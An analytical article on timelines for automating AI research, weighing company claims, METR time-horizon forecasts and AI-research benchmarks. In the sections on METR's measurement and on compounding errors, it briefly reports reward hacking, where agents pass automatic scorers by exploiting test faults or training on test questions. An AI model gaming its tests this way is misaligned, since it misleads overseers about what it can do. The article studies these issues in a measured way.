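# Timelines for automating AI research: where claims outrun the evidence, and how to weigh competing forecasts

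## What automating AI research means, and what has been claimed

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do the work of improving AI. It ranges from a programmer accepting a suggested line of code to a system that decides what to study, runs the experiments and trains its own successor without human direction. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, already give part of this work to their models and want to give them more. Forecasters' dates for when AI will do the rest range from 2027 to the middle of the century.

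In 1965 the mathematician Irving John Good defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. His argument starts with a machine that already beats people at everything, so it does not cover the present period, in which machines do some of the research and people do the rest. It also does not show how fast machines would improve. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, or needs a year of computing, the machines can keep getting better while progress slows.

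Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is the current name for the process in which AI improves AI, which then improves AI further. The term leaves open whether people still take part, and this ambiguity causes much of the confusion over recent claims.

### The work, and how much of it AI could take over

To build a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), a company trains a large neural network on vast amounts of text and other data, trains it further on examples and graded tasks, and tests it before release. Much of the research labour goes into working out how to improve the next training run. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's researchers use AI, divides that labour into six phases, following a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate.

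Suppose a team suspects that a different mix of training data would improve a model's mathematics. The team has to decide whether the idea deserves scarce chips more than competing ideas do, and plan a fair comparison. Then it writes the code, assembles the data and trains several small models. If the results improve, it has to check whether the gain is real or comes from a bug or from test questions that leaked into the data. If the gain is real, the team still has to persuade the people in charge of the main training run to adopt the change. OpenAI observes that a failure at any point can hold up the entire process. Some phases also take longer to check than others. A team can quickly see whether its code runs, but it may take months to see that it chose a poor research direction.

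The milestones below run from the least automation to the most.

| Milestone | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| AI assists | Suggests code, answers questions, finds bugs | Direct every step |
| AI does bounded tasks | Completes a defined piece of work that would take a person hours or days | Set the task, step in when it goes wrong, judge the result |
| Automated coder | All the coding work of an AI company's engineers | Choose the experiments and interpret them |
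| Automated AI researcher | All the research work of an AI company, including the choice of what to study | Supervise, if they wish to |
| Intelligence explosion | Improves itself strongly enough that progress keeps speeding up | Add no further effort or hardware |

An automated AI researcher would not guarantee an intelligence explosion. Interviewed in 2025 for Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimated that perhaps only "double digits" of top researchers drive the biggest innovations. A company with an automated researcher could run thousands or millions of copies, but they would share the same chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* notes that a fixed stock of computing power limits how many experiments can run in parallel, and that each new generation of models could take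 months to train. Forethought's researchers think better algorithms might get round both obstacles, since such improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. Ege Erdil, co-founder of the startup Mechanize, told Transformer that automating research would by itself fall well short of producing enormous progress. Both men named computing power as a serious limit, but they differed over whether better software could overcome it.

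### What the companies have claimed

OpenAI's claims are the easiest to classify because the company defined its terms. In autumn 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted systems at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced AI research by March 2028, as The Information reported. On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern level, which it defined as a system able to do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled person a few days. This is the bounded-task milestone, and OpenAI did not claim a higher one. Its staff still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents write. OpenAI also reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's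 AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) correctly treats this figure as a measure of work handed over, which is little evidence of how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI's 2028 target is an "automated AI researcher" that "can work under human supervision to further progress on deep ...". This description is more modest than the name, which suggests a system that does all of a company's research. OpenAI does not specify who will pick the questions, so it could declare the target met in March 2028 while people still choose what to study.

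Google executives have claimed more than the company's own measurements show. In a roundtable video that Google released on October 14, 2026, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was starting to enter the loop of recursive self-improvement. He described researchers and the current Gemini model working together on the next version, so people are still part of the loop. 凤凰网's *布林称谷歌Gemini 4模型开始自助研发* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider story, also cites Vihan Jain, who leads Google DeepMind's work on self-improvement. He said the team that refines models after their initial training had begun to ask for a quota of the new Gemini 4 Argon model instead of raw chips.

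The safety report for that same model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), describes less progress. It states that "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that AI has automated some components while humans remain involved. A Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), gives the report's figures. AI had written more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but in September staff had fully delegated only 11.9% of code changes to an agent, up from 7.5% in April, and about 88% still needed human edits. DeepMind therefore looks close to an automated coder when measured by the share of code AI writes, but far from one when measured by the share of changes fully delegated.

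DeepMind also tracks Gemini's improvement with an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.091 points a month before April 1, 2026 and by 0.118 afterward, an increase of about 30% that was not statistically significant. A few months of data can hardly distinguish a 30% speed-up from none, so the result is evidence against a large acceleration but doesn't rule out a moderate one. The assessment also drew on a survey of just 12 senior staff.

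Six weeks later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement were behind the faster pace of Gemini releases and gains, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026). GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini entwickelt sich jetzt selbst* (2026) reports that in certain parts of the research process DeepMind's models now test hypotheses, train trial models and evaluate them without help, and that agents control a share of Gemini's computing power. No automatic process produces the next Gemini, and Kavukcuoglu insisted on human oversight. He gave no figure for the size of the effect of self-improvement, according to unwire.hk's *AI 自我改進帶動 Gemini 能力躍升 Google DeepMind 主管稱仍須保留人類監督* (2026). Without a figure, an outsider cannot tell whether something changed between October and the end of November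 or Kavukcuoglu described much the same state of affairs in bolder words.

Anthropic's statements have also changed. In June 2026 the company wrote, in a passage that Scientific American quoted, "We are not there yet, and recursive self-improvement is not inevitable." In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". In October, Gladstone AI published interviews with researchers, largely from Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, most of whom expected it to begin in three to twelve months. Amodei and these researchers are probably using the term differently, since a single event could hardly have started in September and still be months away in October. Amodei's claim makes sense if the term covers AI that speeds up human researchers, but the researchers' forecast makes sense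 only if it means a higher level of automation.

### When evidence for one milestone stands in for another

On May 4, 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the most explicit forecast from inside a company. In his newsletter essay *Automating AI Research*, he gave "a likely chance (60%+)" that "no-human-involved AI R&D" happens by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. He described this as a system "powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor", but near the end of the essay he described it as a frontier model that "is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". The two descriptions are not equivalent, because training a successor is a narrower job than designing one, and observers could argue for years over what a system could plausibly do, particularly if no company lets it try.

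Clark collects test results on repairing software, reproducing published papers, tuning code for specialised chips and fine-tuning small models. Most of these results had climbed steeply within a few years, and he concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering and perhaps all of it. He then extends the forecast to research. He argues that most progress in the field comes from people who scale up a working system, see what breaks and fix it, so an AI system with no original ideas could still improve itself, though more slowly than an inventive one. He adds that models may also become inventive if scaling trends continue.

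Clark acknowledges that the evidence for extending the claim to research is much weaker. He thinks AI "cannot yet invent radical new ideas" and says it is unclear how much of research, as distinct from engineering, AI can automate. AI agents had beaten a human-designed baseline on an AI safety problem, but only at small scale, and the method had not carried over to a production model. Nothing in ten years has matched Move 37, the startling move that the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 Go match, and Clark counts this as weak evidence against his own view. He gives 2027 only a 30% chance because of the creativity he finds missing. He says that if the event has not happened by the end of 2028, he will conclude that the current approach has some fundamental deficiency.

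He also concedes that every benchmark has flaws and asks readers to look at the aggregate trend. Flaws peculiar to each test tend to cancel out in the aggregate, but flaws the tests share do not. In nearly all of Clark's tests, someone else has chosen the problem and a computer can calculate the score, so adding more of these tests provides no more evidence about a system's ability to choose problems.

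A reply on Substack, *Will We See AI with Recursive Self Improvement in 2028?*, presses this objection and puts the chance of AI improving itself without humans by 2028 below 10%. It accepts that AI is already accelerating researchers, but argues that nobody has shown a system that can choose research directions, divide up scarce computing power, debug a failing training run across thousands of chips or interpret an ambiguous result. Errors also compound when each generation builds on the last. For example, a model can raise its measured score by training on the test questions, and its successor inherits the damage.

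The reply's objection to the inference is fair, but it does not justify the 10% figure. The reply relies on tests that models were failing in 2026, while a forecast for 2028 depends on how quickly those failures disappear, which the reply does not estimate. The two numbers also differ partly because they are forecasts of different things. Clark means a system that could plausibly build its successor, while his critic means one that completes the whole research loop with near-perfect reliability, so someone could consistently give the first a 40% chance and the second 10%.

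*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, gives the best short summary of where things stood in autumn 2026. It found that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that "no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors". It also found no systematic reporting by companies on how much of the work AI does, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements trace back to an AI's idea. Kavukcuoglu's unquantified share of Gemini's computing power is one example of this gap. Because the quoted finding covers only disclosed systems, a more autonomous one could exist inside a company without outsiders knowing, though nothing published indicates that one does.

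Even people who agree on the facts draw opposite conclusions from them. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on the automation of AI research, describes some observers who see the laboratories' current use of AI as a sign that full automation is on its way, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Evidence about bounded tasks is consistent with both views.

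### The companies' interest in being believed

These claims are worth money to the people who make them. Anthropic scheduled its share offering for November 18, 2026 and sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Salvaggio. Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* that Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure and related projects, and that some of its investors worry about the return. DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, called recursive self-improvement a "key part of the investment thesis" behind such spending, according to *Google DeepMind Exec Says Unprecedented Capex Is Actually a Bet On 'RSI'*, a repost of a news story.

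A company's motive to exaggerate weakens its unsupported announcements as evidence, but does not make them false. A company that expected its models to take over research would also raise capital and build data centres, and its staff see experiments that outsiders cannot. Statisticians measure the strength of evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. If a company would announce imminent self-improvement almost as readily when it was far away as when it was near, the ratio is close to one and the announcement should barely change anyone's forecast. Figures that others can check deserve more weight, and so do admissions against the company's interest, such as OpenAI's that people still set its research priorities. Safety reports need the same scrutiny for understatement, since a finding of strong acceleration would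 bring demands for tighter controls.

### From a test score to a date

Most forecasts based on measured progress start with benchmarks, and getting from a benchmark score to a date takes several inferences. One is that a high score indicates task ability, meaning success at work that doesn't come with a tidy problem and an answer key. Salvaggio doubts this inference in particular. He argues that developers train models directly on tasks with checkable answers, so gains in code and mathematics need not bring gains in the other abilities that self-improvement requires. He is right that these wider gains are not guaranteed, but they may still occur.

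Task ability then has to produce uplift, which is how many times faster a person or team works with AI than without it. An agent that finishes a day's work in an hour saves little time if a researcher needs most of a day to check it. Uplift has to produce acceleration, which means that AI capabilities improve faster than they did in an earlier period. Researchers who write code three times as fast may still have to wait for the same chips. To predict a date from acceleration, a forecaster must assume that the faster pace holds, grows or fades, and specify in advance which milestone the date refers to.

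Moderate doubt about each inference adds up. If each of the four has an 80% chance of holding, and they are independent, the whole chain has about a 41% chance of holding (0.8⁴). That chance is higher if the inferences tend to hold or fail together.

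## Turning task length into a date

The benchmark that forecasters most often turn into a date comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI researchers and Wall Street investors studying METR's chart for signs that progress is speeding up or fading. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains the chart's appeal. Models soon get top marks on an ordinary benchmark, and researchers replace it with a harder one whose scores are not comparable, so nobody can draw a long trend line. METR put easy and hard tasks on one scale by measuring how long each takes a person.

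### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. It is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for 12 hours.

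METR starts with self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score. It pays contractors, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which is less distorted by very slow attempts than an ordinary average is. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

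Next, METR connects the model to software that lets it use tools and act over many steps, and runs it six times on each task. It then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t))

Here a reflects the model's ability, and b sets how steeply its chance of success falls each time the task doubles in length. That chance is one half when a = b·log₂ t, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b).

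A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can differ widely from one task to the next. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Finally, METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates. On a logarithmic scale the points lie close to a straight line, and its slope gives the horizon's doubling time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method, found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend held and carried over to real software work, AI would handle month-long tasks within five years.

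In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, and published doubling times of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

### From a doubling time to a date

If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the wait for any longer horizon is:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ present horizon)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. A work month is about 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times (log₂ 13.9) to reach it. At 131 days per doubling, that would take 498 days, until June 2027. Reaching a work year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings. The table gives the dates for each of METR's doubling times.

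| Models used for the trend | Doubling time | Work week (40 hours) | Work month (167 hours) | Work year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | July 2026 | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | September 2026 | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | January 2027 | February 2028 | January 2030 |

Although all these dates start from the same model, those for the month and year targets are spread over three years. For the work-year target alone, the choice of fitting window moves the date by more than two years. Changing the target from a work month to a work year pushes the date back by between ten months and almost two years.

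The longest window has the most data, but its early models could only do tasks that take a person seconds. The shortest covers the period when companies began to train models heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that a computer can check. If this training drives progress in 2027, the recent pace is the better guide. But it started with a small share of companies' computing power, and they cannot keep multiplying that share once it is large. The shortest window also has the fewest models, and METR gives no margin of error for its 89-day figure. For the 131-day figure, METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days. That uncertainty alone puts the work year anywhere from April 2028 to May 2029.

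The target is harder to justify than the window, because neither a month nor a year corresponds to a milestone in AI research. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. Engineers divide most large software projects into pieces, so an automated coder might need a horizon of much less than a year. A research programme in which each result determines the next experiment is harder to divide.

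*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, extends METR's trend to the same lengths and describes the resulting dates as extrapolations that hold if the trend continues. Its error bands come from redrawing the sample of models 10,000 times, so they leave out uncertainty about the tasks.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that the software forecasts she had made a month earlier already looked much too conservative. She said the trend from 2019 through 2025 implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she now guessed more than 100 hours (quoted in Import AI, 2026). Reaching 100 hours from Opus 4.6's horizon would require a doubling about every 108 days, a rate between METR's two faster estimates. Cotra also wondered whether the concept starts to break down once tasks take several weeks.

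The formula also assumes that growth stays exponential. METR defends this assumption because an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than either a straight line or a curve in which each doubling comes faster than the last. It rejects an S-shaped trend because it has seen no slowdown, and because the early part of an S-curve looks exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason is a good one for not fitting an S-curve, but it also means the data cannot rule one out.

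### Too few long tasks

Time Horizon 1.1 has 228 tasks, and only 31 take a person eight hours or more. METR has human timings for just five of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest, so there is the least evidence for these long tasks, which matter most for forecasts.

The result is a wide margin of error for the best models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR warned on Twitter that the estimate was extremely noisy and that readers should take the warning literally. If the horizon doubles every 131 days, a true horizon of 66 hours would bring the date for work-month tasks forward to July 2026, and one of 5 hours would delay it to November 2027.

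METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do most of its tasks. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On the two faster trends, the horizon should have passed 40 hours by September 2026, but this suite could not have shown whether it did.

Changing the tasks also changes the trend. When METR moved to the larger suite, its task-length estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Although most of the models and tasks were the same, this brings the projected date for work-year tasks forward by more than eight months. METR attributes the change to new tasks with a slightly different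 spread of difficulty, and concedes that it had no rigid criteria for selecting them.

METR's correction of March 3, 2026 mattered less. It fixed a mistake in regularization, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following the data too closely. According to METR's note *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, the fix lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut sets the trend back by about a third of a doubling, or six weeks at the middle rate. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg reports a later fit of 26 models, with doubling times of about 188 days since 2019 and 129 days since 2023, close to the January figures.

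Errors in the human timings also affect the horizons more than the trend. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks that only one or two people had tried. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to about five months at 131 days per doubling.

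ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might change the trend itself. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest contractors, a task that would take a typical engineer 20 hours might be recorded as taking 10. METR would then understate the length of its hardest tasks, and horizons would be growing faster than it reports.

### Is human time a measure of difficulty?

Some critics reject the scale altogether. *The latest AI scaling graph*, published on cognitive scientist Gary Marcus's Substack in 2025, praised the care that went into METR's tasks but called it a flawed premise to rate a problem by how long an expert needs to solve it. Some jobs that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, are hard for AI, while some that take people a long time are easy for it. If human time had little to do with difficulty for AI, a trend in human time would be of little use for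 prediction.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) acknowledges these mismatches but argues that such a clear trend across very different tasks suggests METR is measuring something real. Success falls as tasks get longer within METR's suite, but the objection is much stronger for work outside it.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian analyzed METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that every doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that this assumption holds fairly well over most of the range but fails between about 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks get longer with hardly any increase in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

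This weakens any forecast fitted to data that includes the easy stretch. GPT-4 entered that stretch in 2023 with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and OpenAI's o1 had left it by December 2024 with a horizon of about 40 minutes. Some of the fast growth in those years was easy, and a model that starts at 12 hours can't repeat those easy gains.

However, growth stayed fast after the easy stretch. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, and a year later Opus 4.6 had about 12 hours. That is 3.6 doublings, or one every 97 days. This rate depends on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which is uncertain. The low end of METR's interval for that model gives one doubling every 149 days, and the high end gives one every 57 days.

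### What counts as success

An agent that fails half the time may still be useful if someone can quickly check its work and rerun it, but an agent that has to work alone for weeks needs to be more reliable. Horizons are much shorter at 80% success. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about 4 hours in early 2026, compared with at least 16 hours at 50%. Going from 4 hours to 16 takes two doublings, so at 131 days per doubling, the 80% horizon reaches a work month in early 2028, while the 50% horizon reaches it in June 2027.

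METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. It does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. In the half-life paper's simple model, an agent runs the same risk of failure in every minute of a task, so its 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon and its 99% horizon about one seventieth. A 12-hour horizon at 50% reliability would then shrink to about ten minutes at 99%.

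Cheating makes the success rate uncertain. An agent can sometimes pass the automatic scorer without doing the task, such as by exploiting a fault in the test, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches for such runs with software and has several people review the suspicious ones. If the reviewers count a cheating run as a failure, they may penalise a model that could have done the task honestly. If they count it as a success, they credit the model with work it didn't do, and if they discard it, they have less data on tasks that are already scarce. In June 2026 METR published three horizon values for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, each treating cheating differently, and cautioned that its figures were not robust. Anyone who uses one of these values as the present horizon in the formula is also choosing how to treat cheating.

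### From tidy tasks to real research

The most serious objection is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He cites differences that METR's own researchers had listed. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for judgement. The agent never has to cooperate or compete with anyone and rarely has to ration a scarce resource, and few tasks penalise mistakes severely. Witkin also considers METR's human sample far too small and biased towards its researchers' peers.

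METR accepts much of this criticism. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. It also says its human times are probably too long, because its contractors come to each task without an employee's background knowledge. In its view, a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. METR defends its sample by saying that the contractors are skilled professionals, most of them from leading universities. That addresses doubts about their competence, but not about the sample's size or representativeness.

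METR's main defence is that it has found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If every kind of work improves at the same rate, a lower starting point only delays the date, but the delay can be long. Each factor of ten adds 3.3 doublings, or about 14 months at the middle rate. If agents' horizon for choosing research directions were a hundredth of their horizon for software, it would reach any given length about two years and five months later.

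In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, published in November 2026, Ramez Naam used data from inside the companies to estimate the 80% horizon on real tasks at about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his allowance for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools. He puts METR-style estimates for the same companies' models at 41 and 33 times as long, or roughly six and nine hours. He derived these from scores on a capabilities index, so some of the gap may come from the conversion. Another part comes from METR's use of people new to the task, which by Naam's account could inflate human times as much as tenfold. Even a tenfold inflation would leave a factor of three or four, and the most obvious explanation for that is the messiness of real work.

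Naam also claims that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts assume, but the growth rate depends on the success rate used to define the horizon. He looked at the 80% level at OpenAI between June and October. OpenAI's November 2026 update reports results on longer tasks. Between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Logistic curves through the middle of those two bands put the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling roughly every five months, which is between METR's two slower rates. On the same curves, the 80% horizon barely grew, from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October.

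These numbers are rough, because the curve rests on only two bands and the 80% points lie far outside them. They suggest that Naam is right about reliable performance, but that his conclusion does not extend to the 50% horizon. They also count against METR's expectation that horizons at different success rates grow together, at least on OpenAI's own work. If the 50% and 80% horizons keep diverging, a date for 50% success will become less and less useful for predicting when agents can work unsupervised.

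On November 20, 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a story in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. They did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, which is part of its own researchers' job, and its staff considered none of them useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and said the result did not surprise him.

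The evaluation-design result is also a problem for the formula. METR can estimate a horizon only when a model succeeds on some tasks and fails on others. When every attempt fails, the formula has no current horizon or doubling time to use, so it cannot give a date for that kind of work.

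## What benchmark scores on AI research tasks show

METR's time horizons put many kinds of task on one scale. Other benchmarks test particular parts of AI research, such as reproducing a paper, entering a machine-learning competition, speeding up training code or improving a small model. A computer scores the result, so developers can compare each new model with the last. Some of these scores have gone from poor to nearly perfect in under two years, and Clark bases much of his forecast for 2028 on them.

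### From rerunning papers to training models

Clark follows two of the older benchmarks. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code behind a published paper, installs the software it needs, reruns the experiments and answers questions about the results. In OpenAI's MLE-bench, agents enter 75 past contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate predictive models. An agent's score is the share of contests in which it does well enough to earn a medal.

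*PaperBench* tests whether agents can repeat a paper's work without its code, according to the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026). This is a much larger job than rerunning the code. The survey also lists RE-Bench, a set of research tasks calibrated against human experts. On benchmarks of this kind, agents can match or beat people on short, well-defined tasks but fall short of experts on longer ones, according to *Automating ML for Science* (2026).

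| Benchmark | Task | Human comparison | Best score at launch or first report | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench | Rerun a paper's code and answer questions about the results | The paper's published results | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 past Kaggle contests | Medal standard among human entrants | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
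| PostTrainBench | Train a small model for one test, with 10 hours and one chip | 51.1% for the developers' own versions | 23.2% (March 2026) | 36.4% (November 2026) |
| Anthropic's training-code task | Make a training program run faster | 4 times as fast after 4 to 8 hours | 2.9 times (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the work of an AI company. It tests post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into a useful assistant. Each agent gets a small raw model, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a common data-centre chip, but no starter code or training data. The benchmark combines four raw models with seven tests, which range from competition mathematics to health advice, to make 28 pairings. The average score gives more weight to tests on which the model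 developers' own post-training brought smaller gains.

The best agent in March, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2%. The raw models scored 7.5% and the versions their developers released scored 51.1%, so the agent achieved 36% of the developers' improvement. In a later version of *PostTrainBench*, for the ICML conference, the best agent scored 27.9% and achieved 47% of the improvement.

Much of this gain was possible without any training. Raw models often get an answer right but give it in the wrong format, and they scored 18.1% when the prompt included a few worked examples. The models that Opus 4.6 trained beat that result on three of the seven tests. The margin was wide only on function calling, which means writing correct commands for software tools, where they scored 75.9% against 1.7%. On school mathematics and coding, they did worse than the untrained models with examples.

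Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30% fairly easily. They thought going from 30% to 50% would be harder, since it probably requires reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model or even a new method. By November agents had passed 30%. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on an updated version of the benchmark. They gave agents a structured workflow and downloaded useful data in advance, but they also used a weaker chip. GPT-5.5 scored about the same in their set-up as on the official leaderboard, so the workflow and data probably explain little of the rise.

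Results on individual tests still vary widely. For one of the four raw models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 44.8% for the developer's version. The agent scored higher on function calling (93.5% to 84%) and lower on creative writing (13.6% to 49.2%). The agent has the advantage of training a model for one test, while the developer has to make a single model good at everything. But developers use thousands of chip-hours on post-training, and the agent gets ten.

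### Why 52 times faster code is not 52 times faster research

Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small language model on an ordinary processor. Claude has to make the program run as fast as possible without failing the same correctness checks. It can rewrite, run and time the code repeatedly. Claude Opus 4 made the program 2.9 times as fast in May 2025. According to Clark, later models reached 16.5 times in November, 30 times in February 2026 and 52 times in April. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the program four times as fast.

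The series is good evidence that Claude improved at this task, because the set-up stayed the same. However, the number 52 is a ratio between two running times of one program, so it does not reflect how long Claude took to find the changes. It also depends on how wasteful the starting code was, and Anthropic warns readers not to treat it as a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have presumably removed much of the waste from the code that trains a frontier model, so a 52-fold speed-up is unlikely there. Dividing 52 by 4 does not measure Claude's advantage over a person, because Anthropic does not report how far the person would get with more time.

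Even a real 52-fold speedup in training would speed up a whole project by less, because training runs are only part of the work. Suppose a team spends half its time waiting for training runs. If the runs become 52 times as fast, the project takes 51% as long, so the team works almost twice as fast. If waiting takes up only a tenth of the time, the team works 11% faster.

### How agents do on the companies' own work

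The companies also grade the work that their staff hand to agents. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. Success rates generally rose between January and July 2026, but over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI does not distinguish a one-line correction from a major intervention, but it says agents still require significant steering, especially on complex work.

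OpenAI's November update reports that agents succeeded on 35% of tasks of this length in October. If more than half of those successes still involved a person, agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks alone.

The trend in these figures is harder to interpret than a trend in benchmark scores, because researchers choose which tasks to delegate. OpenAI observes that they are delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before. If the tasks within a length group have also become harder, the success rate understates how much the agents improved. It could also overstate the improvement, because OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those may include some of the hardest.

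Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that real AI research is harder for AI than benchmarks suggest. From OpenAI's chart, he infers that the time horizon at 80% reliability stayed flat at about 15 minutes, while OpenAI reports that success rates rose. Both can be right, because the 80% horizon depends mainly on short tasks and can stay flat while agents improve on long ones.

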